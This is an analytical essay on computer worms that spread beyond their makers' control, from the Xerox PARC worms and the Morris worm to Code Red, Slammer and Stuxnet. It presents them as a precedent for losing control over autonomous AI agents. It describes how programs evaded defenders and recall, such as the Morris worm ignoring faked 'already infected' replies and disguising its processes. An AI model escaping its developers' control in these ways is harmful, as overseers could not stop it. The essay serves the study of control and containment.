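# Computer worms that escaped their creators' control as a precedent for uncontrolled AI

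## What a worm is and what it means to control one

A computer worm is a program that runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other machines. Researchers at a Xerox laboratory in California wrote the first programs called worms in the late 1970s to put idle office computers to use. Most later worms had no such useful purpose, and some were very expensive. Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* (2002) cites an estimated cost of more than $2.6 billion for the Code Red worm and its successors. Some worms have spread faster, gone further or done more damage than their makers wanted.

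That last group interests people who study artificial intelligence, because worms and AI systems can both act without an operator. Once someone releases a worm, it finds new machines and copies itself to them. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions on computers over many steps, can also run unattended, but it works out its steps as it goes, while a worm follows fixed code. In AI, loss of control means that a system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it. Worms offer several decades of cases in which people released a program and could not call it back. Whether those cases are a good guide to AI depends partly on what "control" over a program means, which the worms themselves can help clarify.

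### The terms

Malware is software that acts on a computer against the interests or wishes of the computer's owner. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) uses a narrower definition, which requires an intent to destroy data or otherwise compromise the victim's system. The wider definition suits worms better because a worm can do a lot of harm that nobody intended.

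The usual distinction between a worm and a virus comes from *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), by Eugene Spafford of Purdue University. A worm can run independently and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. In practice, a virus, unlike a worm, usually can't run until somebody opens a file or starts a program.

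Some people wanted to call the Morris worm of 1988 a virus because they considered it destructive and, based on the Xerox experiments, thought of worms as useful. Spafford replied that intent and effect are hard to judge (not everyone agreed that the 1988 program was destructive) and that programs should be named for how they spread. By that definition, a worm can be well meant, as the Xerox worms were.

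The line is less clear than the definitions suggest. ILOVEYOU, which spread worldwide by email in May 2000, ran only when a recipient opened the attachment. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), considers it closer to a Trojan horse, a program that looks harmless but hides a malicious purpose. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (2003), count it among the worms that need a person to activate them. Souppaya and Scarfone consider the old categories much less useful than they were, because most malware now combines methods. For questions of control, though, it still matters a lot whether each new copy has to wait for a person to act.

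In July 2002 the security researcher David Litchfield found a vulnerability in Microsoft's database program, SQL Server. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend to allow. Microsoft released a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, before the public learned of the problem. On 25 January 2003 somebody released a worm containing an exploit for this vulnerability, meaning code that takes advantage of it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines whose owners had not applied the patch.

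The worm, which became known as Slammer, had no malicious payload. The payload is the part of a worm that does something other than spread, such as deleting files or attacking a website. According to Weaver and colleagues, having no working payload is by far the most common case. A worm without one can still do harm. Slammer's copies sent out so much traffic that they overloaded the networks around them. Flights were cancelled, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, had trouble with its data-entry terminals.

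### How a worm grows

The simplest worms look for victims at random. A copy picks a network address, tries its exploit there, and moves on to another address whether or not the exploit worked. Most attempts fail, but each success creates a new copy that starts searching too. While nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, the number of new infections per minute is proportional to the number of machines already infected, so growth is exponential. Later, each copy still searches at the same rate but more often reaches machines that are already infected, so the total number of infections levels off.

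Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), showed that an equation long familiar from the study of epidemics describes this well:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines at time t, and dI/dt is its rate of increase. N is the total number of vulnerable machines the worm can reach. β is the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per unit of time at the start, when almost all the others are uninfected. The bracket, 1 − I/N, is the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. Early on it is close to 1, so the equation is approximately dI/dt = βI, which is exponential growth. When half the machines are infected, each copy infects new machines at half its original rate. When I reaches N, the bracket is zero and growth stops.

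The model assumes that N is fixed, β is the same for every machine, copies choose targets completely at random, and infected machines stay infected. None of these assumptions is quite true, since people patch and unplug machines while a worm is spreading, but the model still fits well. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web servers, infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001, and Moore and colleagues matched its growth with N at 360,000 and β at 1.6 per hour. In the model, growth is fastest when half the machines are infected. The rate is then βN/4, or 2,400 new machines a minute with these values. The measured peak was a little over 2,000, though a gap in the data began at about that moment.

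β depends on how many addresses a copy tries per second and how common vulnerable machines are among those addresses. A copy of Code Red tried about 11 addresses a second, while a copy of Slammer averaged about 4,000 in the early phase. Patching lowers β by making vulnerable machines rarer. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001 with the same code, Staniford and colleagues found that its β had dropped from 1.8 per hour (their fit for the July outbreak) to about 0.7. They concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the meantime.

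*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one, for Slammer in its first minute. A worm that starts on one machine needs about 12.6 doublings (log₂ 6,000) to reach 6,000 machines, the upper end of Spafford's estimate for the Morris worm. That would take about 7.7 hours at Code Red's pace and about 107 seconds at Slammer's. Both worms had many more than 6,000 machines to infect, so the slowdown in growth as uninfected machines run out barely affects these times.

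These doubling times are probably somewhat too long. Moore and colleagues equate a doubling time of 8.5 seconds with each infected machine finding seven new victims per minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. But new victims start searching immediately and infect others, so the equation gives a shorter doubling time, (ln 2)/β, which is about 6 seconds for Slammer and about 26 minutes for Code Red with β at 1.6. The two answers then become roughly 75 seconds and 5.4 hours.

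People had part of a day to react to Code Red but no useful time to react to Slammer, which infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines in its first ten minutes. Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, even though it was a Saturday. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread.

### Four powers that a maker can keep or lose

Control over a worm can mean several things. Its maker may be able to control its rate (how fast it multiplies), its reach (which machines it enters), and its effect (what it does to those machines and to the people who depend on them). The maker may also have the power of recall, which is the ability to stop all the copies after release.

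This division is an aid to analysis, not an established scheme. Published classifications divide worms differently. Weaver and colleagues, for example, sort them by how they discover targets, how they travel, what activates them, what payload they carry and who might want to release them, which are the things a defender needs to know. The four powers are about the maker, and especially what the maker can still decide once the program is out.

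It is easy to get wrong how fast a worm will spread. In the first version of Code Red, every copy mistakenly worked through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly tried machines that older copies had already tried, and the worm infected few machines. The version that infected 359,000 machines was nearly identical, except that each copy generated its own list. If such a small correction can make a weak worm spread globally, a small error could presumably do the same to a worm that its maker meant to keep slow.

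A maker who programs a worm to spread to random addresses gives up most control over its reach, because it will go wherever the vulnerable software is. Moore and colleagues traced about 43 percent of Slammer's infected addresses to the United States, 12 percent to South Korea and 6 percent to China, a distribution that shows no sign of anyone picking targets.

A worm's effects can extend to machines it cannot infect. Code Red could infect only one kind of web server, but its attempts to spread also crashed or restarted routers, modems and printers. The effects also depend on how fast the worm spreads. Slammer did its damage through the volume of traffic it generated, and a slower worm with the same empty payload might have gone unnoticed for some time.

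Unlike the other three, recall requires the maker to prepare for it before release. *Strategies of Computer Worms* (Szor, 2005) describes two optional components that bear on it. One is a remote-control module, without which the author cannot send orders to the copies. The other is a "life-cycle manager", a routine that stops the worm after a set period, but many worms have faulty ones and never stop. Code Red had an internal cut-off and stopped spreading on 19 July at midnight, Universal Time. But some infected computers had the wrong date on their clocks, and they kept the worm active until its schedule allowed it to spread again in August. A timer like this is also weaker than recall because the maker cannot bring the date forward after discovering a problem.

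### The Xerox worm

The experiments that gave worms their name are a good test of this division, because their makers were competent, careful and meant no harm. John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. *Worms and Distributed Computations* (Cox, 2008) explains that an Alto could run only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home, leaving the machine free. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes the pair's attempt to use these idle machines as one large computer.

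A PARC worm consisted of segments, one per machine. Each segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy, and the segments sent one another regular status reports. When a segment stopped reporting, the others removed it from their lists, and one of them searched for an idle machine to replace it by querying other machines one at a time. When it found one, it sent it a request to restart and load its new program from the segment.

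In theory, the makers had full control over a worm's size, reach and effects. The number in each segment capped the worm's size. The worm could spread only to machines that accepted a request to restart, because the Alto's design provided no way to seize a machine from outside. Shoch and Hupp also left out of every worm the software needed to write to a local disk, so that colleagues could trust the worms on a machine that still had a disk in it. The worms performed modest tasks. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another worked as an alarm clock that rang the user's telephone.

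One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test the control mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. They never established the cause for certain, but they guessed that one copy of the worm had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly. If so, the worm would always have been short of a segment and would have kept taking over new machines to fill the gap, each of which crashed before it could join the worm.

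Nobody could tell from the crashed machines where the surviving segments were. The building was large, and some of the computers that might have been running them were in locked rooms. But Shoch and Hupp had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in a way to stop the worms in an emergency. From a separate control program, they sent a special message ordering every running worm to stop. This stopped all the worms, but about 100 machines were still down. A crashed Alto could not be restarted over the network, so somebody had to walk to each one.

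The worm's makers kept some of the four powers that night and lost others. They kept full power of recall. They partly lost control over its effect, because machines crashed, but the worm still had no means of writing to anyone's disk. The outer limit on reach also held, since the worm stayed on Xerox's own machines and entered only those that accepted it. Within that limit, it went through far more machines than its makers intended. A worm meant for a few machines that goes through a hundred has arguably escaped control over both rate and reach, and the case gives no clear way to choose between them.

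The recall worked partly because of where the worm was running. Xerox owned all the machines, so Shoch and Hupp did not need an outsider's permission or help. The machines shared one network, so a packet could reach every running copy. Nobody was trying to keep the worm running, whereas Szor reports often finding variants of later worms that someone had altered to remove the author's stopping date. The stop command was also already in the code. Without it, Shoch and Hupp would have had to search the building for running segments, including in locked rooms. They may also have been lucky, because if their guess about the corrupted copy was right, similar damage to the stop routine could have left that copy unable to stop.

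Shoch and Hupp describe another way for a worm to outgrow its limit. A two-segment worm has one segment at each end of a network cable, and someone briefly disconnects the repeater in the middle. Each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement, so when the repeater is reconnected there are two worms of two segments each. Every segment has followed its instructions correctly, but neither of the original two could detect that the other was still running.

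Their main remedy was to have segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that kept having trouble receiving reports was programmed to treat itself as faulty and shut down. They also wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the network from outside the worm and could automatically shrink or shut down a worm that grew past certain limits. The watcher kept a log, which helped them work out afterwards what had gone wrong. After the initial test period, the worms ran without fault, one of them for more than a month, until someone deliberately stopped them.

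Shoch and Hupp ended their paper by recommending further research. Twenty years later, Moore and colleagues wrote that researchers had given up on worms as tools once they saw how serious a malfunction could be.

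## The Morris worm: losing control of how fast a program multiplies

Six years after Shoch and Hupp published their paper, Robert Tappan Morris released a worm onto other people's computers. Morris was a first-year computer science PhD student at Cornell University, and he began writing the program in October 1988 to demonstrate how poor computer network security was. On the evening of 2 November he released it onto the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, government laboratories and military sites. Within hours many of them were too overloaded to use. Morris had foreseen that danger and written code to prevent it.

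### What Morris wanted

The best account of Morris's aims is in *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. He wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. He meant it to use little computing time, so it would not interfere with anyone's work, and to be hard to find and read, so other programmers could not easily kill it. It could enter a machine in four ways: through a flaw in a mail program, through a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, through arrangements that let users of one machine log in to another without a password, and by guessing passwords.

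Several teams captured copies of the worm and reconstructed its code. Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, reports that the worm changed no files, deleted only its own, and did not send anyone the passwords it guessed. To stay hidden, it ran under the name of a common system program and kept replacing itself with a new process.

Morris deliberately gave up most control over where the worm spread, although it could run only on two makes of computer with Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. He could not recall it once it was released. Spafford found nothing in the code that could halt its spread, and the closest thing to a stop was shutting down a computer, which killed the copies on it. Morris meant the worm to have almost no effect on the machines it entered, but its effect depended on how many copies each machine was running.

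### The one-in-seven rule

Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down, make the worm easier to notice and eventually crash the computer. So, in the court's account, he had the worm ask each machine whether it already held a copy, and copy itself there only if the answer was no. But other programmers could protect their machines by making them answer yes falsely. To get round this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. He underestimated how many queries a machine would receive, so the worm made far more copies than he had expected.

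Suppose that copies elsewhere on the network query an infected machine 70 times an hour. If the worm accepted every yes, the machine would go on running one copy. Under the one-in-seven rule, it gains ten more in an hour. Each new copy also queries other machines, which gain extra copies of their own and send more queries in return. If every machine in a group starts with one copy, the average number of copies per machine, m, grows according to

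dm/dt = qrm

where q is the number of queries an hour that each copy sends to machines already infected, and r is the share of yes answers that the worm ignores. With q at 70 and r at 1/7, m doubles about every four minutes. No real machine could keep that up, because the copies would slow one another down, but nothing else in the design would stop the growth. Unlike the spread to new machines, the piling up of copies on infected ones does not level off as uninfected machines run out.

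A ratio of one in 1,000 would have slowed this growth by a factor of about 143. At 70 queries an hour, a machine would have gained its first extra copy after about 14 hours, and m would have doubled about every ten hours. The rule would still have served its purpose, because a machine that falsely answered yes would have kept the worm out for about 14 hours instead of six minutes, which is still a short delay for a worm that its maker hoped nobody would notice.

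Morris also expected restarts to keep the numbers down, since people typically shut a computer down every week or two. With weekly restarts and the one-in-seven rule, the number of copies in the model stays stable only if each copy sends fewer than one query a day to infected machines. With a one-in-1,000 rule, the limit is about six an hour. Spafford's chronology records that one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours, or over 30 an hour, through only one of the worm's ways in. An unknown number of copies made those attempts, so the log doesn't give a value for q, but a rate that high seems unlikely if each copy sent only one query a day.

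The Morris worm checked whether a computer was already infected before copying itself there. If it had always stopped when the answer was yes, Morris could have limited the number of copies, but other programmers could have blocked the worm by faking that answer. He made the worm sometimes ignore a yes so that they couldn't block it, and so lost control of how fast it multiplied.

### What the code did

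The court's description is simpler than the code. Spafford found that the worm copied itself first and checked for other copies afterwards. A new copy tried to contact any other copy on the same machine, and if it succeeded, the worm picked one of the two at random to quit. One new copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped this check and became what Spafford calls "immortal". The ratio applied to these new copies, not to every seventh "yes" answer. Over many attempts the result is much the same, because about one in seven of the copies that reach an infected machine stays for good.

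The order of events made the overload worse. A machine had to receive, build and start a new copy of the worm before the copy checked for an existing infection, whereas in the court's version an already infected machine had almost no work to do. According to Seeley, the new copy also tried to infect at least one other machine before checking. Even a copy marked to quit kept running until it had done a fair amount of password guessing. New copies also started without their parents' lists of infected machines, so they kept trying to reinfect their parents' machines and one another's.

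The check often failed as well. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that took the program apart, describes several timing errors. If a few copies reached an uninfected machine within seconds of each other, each looked for an existing copy and found none. One of them then answered the checks from later copies, and the others became permanent. On a slow machine, two copies could run out of time while exchanging messages, and then neither quit. The check became less likely to work as a machine became more overloaded, and each failure added to the load.

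These analyses differ on the main cause of the overload. Spafford thought it was probably the immortal copies, Seeley called the one-in-seven test one of several causes, and Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing errors. Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributed, although Seeley's group wanted to simulate the worm to understand its design better. A ratio of one in 1,000 would have removed one large source of permanent copies but left the others, so it might only have delayed the overload.

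Seeley's log from the University of Utah shows how quickly copies built up. On the computer science department's main machine, the load (the average number of jobs waiting to run) was normally between 0.5 and 2 in the evening. It reached 5 about half an hour after the worm arrived and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. An administrator killed all the copies, but 21 minutes later the load was 27. He then shut the machine down and restarted it. Half an hour after the shutdown the load was 37, even though he had kept killing copies. Morris had relied on restarts to clear out copies, but they could not keep the number down when reinfection took only minutes.

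### How many machines, and at what cost

Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. In his 2003 retrospective, Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000 at the height of the attack, or 5 to 10 percent of the Internet, but cites only "some estimates" for the range. In his earlier paper, he put the share below 5 percent, which would be fewer than 3,000. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator known for tracking down a computer intruder, surveyed the network at the time. In *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), he reported 2,000 infected machines within 15 hours and thought the total was only a couple of thousand.

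The figure of 6,000 infected computers, still repeated today, began as a guess. Eichin and Rochlis recount that on the evening of 3 November, two MIT officials told a visiting television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. The 60,000 came from a presentation at a meeting of Internet engineers the month before, but the 10 percent was "a pure guess", and some reporters applied it to the whole Internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, later told much the same story, but described both numbers as guesses. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, repeated the 6,000 but qualified it with "reportedly".

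Cornell set up a commission to investigate the worm. In *A nice summary of the Cornell report*, Comer (1989) passed on to other researchers a version of a university newspaper article summarising the commission's report. According to that version, the commission could not confirm the figure of 6,000 infected computers but was sure that the number was in the thousands. An estimate of two or three thousand is better supported, since Stoll at least based his figure on a survey.

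The cost is also uncertain. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation, and an installation could have many computers. Stoll estimated the total at between $100,000 and $10 million. An association of computer security firms estimated about $96 million, which the Cornell commission called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". Even if the worm infected 6,000 machines, $96 million would be $16,000 per machine. The losses were mostly computing time and staff time. The GAO found no sign of permanent damage but warned that the worm could have caused a great deal with a few changes to the program.

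### The warning that arrived too late

Morris soon noticed that the worm was multiplying much faster than he had expected. He had no way to send it commands, so he needed other people to stop it. He contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network engineers at 3.34 am on 3 November. Sudduth listed three brief steps for keeping the worm out and ended by saying he hoped the whole thing was a hoax.

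The remedy was a good one because it covered a flaw that no defender is known to have identified by then, in the program that gave out information about users. A programmer at Berkeley found the flaw about four and a half hours later, but his colleagues did not read his message for another 12 hours. An MIT programmer independently reproduced the attack at about seven that evening. If Sudduth's message had gone through promptly, defenders could have had this part of the remedy most of a day earlier.

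The court blamed a clogged network for the message's delay. Seeley writes more specifically that the administrators of a mail gateway on its route had shut the gateway down to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis say the gateway delayed the message by 20 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce from the message show almost 47, which fits Seeley's "almost two days".

Meanwhile, other people were working out a remedy for themselves. Staff at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed an unusual load on a machine soon after 10 p.m. Eastern time. By about 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after the worm first appeared, they had interim measures, including a preliminary patch for the mail program and advice to rename the software tools that the worm needed to build its copies. But that afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm had got back into patched machines by another route. Spafford writes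 that people at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that this could happen, but had not publicised it.

Many sites had shut off their mail or disconnected from the network in response. Eichin and Rochlis rate disconnecting as very effective at protecting a clean site from the worm, if inconvenient. Shutting off only the mail was a mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the site could no longer receive the fixes. When a site that relayed mail shut it off, the sites that relied on it lost their mail too. A warning that Spafford sent at 8.18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until nine in the evening. Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program that the worm exploited, said in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that people disconnected out of fear and so lost their main means of communication, which slowed the recovery.

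Berkeley and MIT stayed connected throughout and shared their work on the worm's code. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), an official memo to the Internet's engineers, reports that people had removed the worm from most computers within 48 to 72 hours. Network monitors still recorded infection attempts in early December. Those involved met and concluded that the recovery was quick almost entirely because of informal contacts among Unix experts, since there was no formal arrangement for such an emergency. The US defence research agency soon set up a response team, CERT, to provide one.

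### Intending the access but not the damage

It was not obvious that Morris had committed a crime, because he did not seem to have wanted the damage. The GAO noted in June 1989 that the most relevant federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, was untested in such cases and left some terms undefined. The act punished anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damaged information or prevented its authorized use, if the loss was at least $1,000. These computers included those used by the government or a bank. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

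On appeal, Morris argued that the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, so the government had to prove he meant to stop people using their computers. The act's history gave him some support. A Senate report said the provision was meant to penalize people who intentionally damage data, and a House report called the offence a "malicious damage" felony. The government replied that a comma separated the access from the damage, so "intentionally" applied only to the access.

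The Second Circuit found the comma inconclusive and gave more weight to how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version used "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", which it put only before the access. Congress made the change to protect people who accidentally got into someone else's files, which also suggested that the intent requirement was about access. The court concluded that the government had to prove only that Morris intended the unauthorized access.

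Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he already had, since he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send mail to other machines on the network. The court rejected this too, because he had exploited a flaw in the mail program to get in, rather than using it to send mail. He had also designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. Although the worm, not Morris, found those computers, he had built it to enter machines without permission, and that was enough for the jury to find that he intended the access.

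Under this ruling, someone who deliberately releases a program to break into other people's computers is responsible for the damage it does, even if the damage results from a miscalculation. But prosecutors still have to show that someone intended the access. Reynolds describes computer scientists who believed that the worm had escaped by accident during testing. If they had been right, and Morris had meant to keep it on machines he was allowed to use, the same provision might not have covered him, however much harm followed. The evidence was against them. Spafford noted that starting the worm required a complicated set of instructions, and the court found that Morris released it from a computer at MIT to hide its connection with Cornell. If an AI agent enters a computer when nobody meant it to, the lack of intent could decide the case.

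The Cornell commission applied a different standard. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and accused Morris of "reckless disregard" of those consequences, which does not require an intention to cause harm. The commission found no evidence that he intended the worm to multiply uncontrollably. It thought he probably meant the worm to spread widely and probably did not mean it to destroy data. It also found that he had made only minimal efforts to stop the worm and had told nobody in a position of responsibility about it.

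The commission had to rely partly on files from Morris's computer account, because he declined an interview on his lawyer's advice. But the trial record supports the finding of recklessness. Morris wrote the check because he knew that extra copies could crash a machine, yet he then weakened it and released the worm on a network he did not own. In his defence, he had thought about the risk and believed that one in seven was low enough, though he could have tested that belief on a few isolated machines.

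A rule based on recklessness could cover cases that the 1986 provision did not, including a program that escapes from a careless test. It would require proof that the program's makers ran it when they knew, or should have known, that it might get out, even if no one intended it to enter any outside computer.

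## Stuxnet: losing control of where a program goes

Morris let his worm go almost anywhere, but the makers of Stuxnet wanted theirs to reach one place, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. They wrote a payload to damage the plant's centrifuges and leave other machinery alone. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reported a copy. By the end of September the worm had infected about 100,000 computers. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) named the United States and Israel as its developers and reported that a programming error had let it out of the plant. Most of the specialists who analyzed the worm say instead that it started outside the plant and spread from there.

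### The plant and the gap around it

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Natanz had thousands of centrifuges, in groups of 164 called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study by a specialist in industrial control systems, describes Iran's model as an obsolete design that broke often. Iran coped by building replacements faster than centrifuges failed, and by installing a protection system that shut off a failing machine while the rest of the cascade kept running.

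Industrial controllers, small computers that operate valves and motors, ran both the protection system and the centrifuge drives. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. The plant had an air gap, meaning no connection to the internet, so nobody could attack the controllers remotely. Someone had to carry the program in on a laptop or a USB stick. If the makers could not choose which laptop or stick, they could improve their chances with a program that copied itself to many of them.

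The first known version hardly spread. According to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*, it was in use by November 2007 and travelled only inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. A May 2026 Zero Day article, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, reports that a Dutch mole secretly installed it on machines in Iran. A version from June 2009 could also copy itself across a local network and onto USB sticks, even on computers without the Siemens software. Langner infers that the makers had either lost direct access to the people who worked on the plant's systems or now wanted to attack equipment maintained by other contractors they could not reach.

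The payload also changed. The 2007 version closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, while the control room saw a looped 21-second recording of normal readings. From 2009 the worm instead sped the rotors up by about a third for 15 minutes and, roughly a month later, slowed them almost to a stop before bringing them back to speed. Langner thinks both payloads were meant to wear the centrifuges out gradually, because hundreds failing at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

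### The limits that the makers built in

The most important limit was in the payload, which altered a controller only if the attached equipment had a particular configuration. Langner matched that configuration in detail to Natanz. On any other computer, the worm could install itself and spread, but it had nothing to sabotage.

*Stuxnet Dossier*, a February 2011 report by the security company Symantec, describes several limits on the worm's spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection. The worm also checked the date and would not install itself after 24 June 2012. It quit if it found a particular setting on a computer, perhaps so that its makers could protect chosen machines. Stuxnet tried only computers that were on the same local network as an infected machine or that shared files or USB sticks with it, whereas Code Red and Slammer tried random addresses across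 the internet.

The limit of three infections per USB stick slowed the worm but did not contain it. Suppose every infected computer passes the worm to one new stick, which people then plug into three clean computers. One infection leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, and the total passes 100,000 in the eleventh round. The chain dies out only if each infected computer infects fewer than one other on average. At three infections per stick, that means fewer than one in three infected computers can pass on a stick that infects three more. The worm's creators could not control how often people shared sticks, and the worm could also spread through local networks.

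The makers also kept some remote control. Each copy that could get online reported to two servers, which could send it new code, and copies on the same local network passed updates to one another. But the computers that mattered most were unlikely to have an internet connection, which made a worm useful for reaching them but also made it hard to send the worm new instructions. The makers therefore had to put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm before releasing it.

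Stuxnet's makers were even less able to call off an attack once it had begun. Langner points out that the worm contained nothing that could remove the malicious code from an infected controller, so they could not have stopped the attack unless the engineers at Natanz reloaded their controllers. By the same reasoning, the stop date would have ended new infections but left altered controllers as they were. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the two servers, and from then on the copies in Iran ran without outside instructions.

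### How far it went

Symantec began monitoring traffic to the worm's servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and the traffic came from more than 155 countries. The true total was probably higher, because the count left out computers that could not reach the servers. Iran's share was probably higher too, since new infections there disappeared from the data on 22 August, most likely because connections to the servers had been blocked. *Stuxnet* (2014), by Kaspersky, another security company, puts the total in the hundreds of thousands.

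Stuxnet's spread is unusually well documented because each copy carried a log. Whenever a copy infected a computer, it added the computer's name, network and time of infection to the log. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky analysed more than 2,000 copies from its own collection and named the five organisations, though it could not determine which of two companies the last one was. At least four of the five were outside suppliers, mostly of industrial automation, whose staff or files might eventually reach Natanz.

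Most of the known spread came from one of these companies, Behpajooh in Isfahan. The makers infected it in June 2009, March 2010 and May 2010. The first and third infections hardly spread, but the second led to a global epidemic, and the version used in that attack accounts for 69 percent of the infections that Symantec traced. Kaspersky thinks this happened because the worm passed from Behpajooh on 24 April 2010 to another company, most likely Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker, which had a huge number of computers and links to dozens of other firms. By July, this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

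The version used in May was almost identical to the one used in March. With Code Red, a small correction to the code turned a worm that spread poorly into a global one. How far each version of Stuxnet spread seems to have depended instead on which computer the makers infected first and whom its owner did business with, although Symantec warns that the copies it recovered may not be representative. If that is right, the makers could not have learned how far Stuxnet would spread by testing its code.

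### What happened to the centrifuges

The damage at Natanz is less certain than the worm's spread. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case on the law of armed conflict named after Sanger's article, reprints two estimates. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, reported in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials told Sanger that the worm had temporarily taken out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running, but they dated this to the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the worm's discovery.

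The numbers match but the dates differ, so there may have been two episodes, or somebody may have misdated one. Officials also told Sanger that they sent newer versions into the plant that summer. All the copies Symantec had collected by February 2011 belonged to three versions, the latest compiled in April 2010. This is weak evidence against the officials' dates, since Symantec would not have collected a version that never left the plant.

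It is also uncertain whether the worm broke the centrifuges. Centrifuges of this model often broke anyway, although the Institute considered 1,000 failures more than expected. It called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but left the question open, because parts of the attack were still unknown and the plant's control system might have protected the centrifuges. Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers the worm infected. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", which supports the general claim, but he gave no figure.

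Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme have even weaker support. Langner put it at two years. Yet he accepts that the worm neither destroyed a substantial number of centrifuges nor significantly reduced the output of enriched uranium, and he reports that in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock. Replacing 1,000 would have used a fifth of the spares. A two-year delay would therefore have to come mostly from engineers looking for faults in working equipment and losing confidence in their own work. Langner thinks the worm's makers intended this, which is plausible, but the resulting delay is very hard to measure because Iran's engineers had struggled with the centrifuge design for years before the worm arrived.

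The Institute said only that the worm may have set Iran back "at least for a while". *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses Stuxnet as an example of a cyber attack whose effects were temporary and reversible, as they have often been. The paper adds that Stuxnet's task was easy in one respect, because it did not have to destroy particular centrifuges at a particular time.

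Stuxnet was built to break industrial equipment and got onto at least 100,000 computers, but Natanz is the only site where it is known to have damaged machinery. Zero Day reports that some infected computers elsewhere crashed, which led to the worm's discovery. Its makers lost control of where it spread but largely kept control of what it did. The Morris worm, by contrast, had no destructive payload but disrupted a good part of the internet.

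### Two accounts of the escape

According to Sanger, the makers meant the worm to stay on the machines at Natanz. In passages that D'Ascanio reprints, officials blame an error in the code, which let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while that computer was connected to the centrifuges. The engineer later took the computer out of the plant and connected it to the internet. The worm did not detect that its environment had changed and began copying itself around the world. One official told President Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code.

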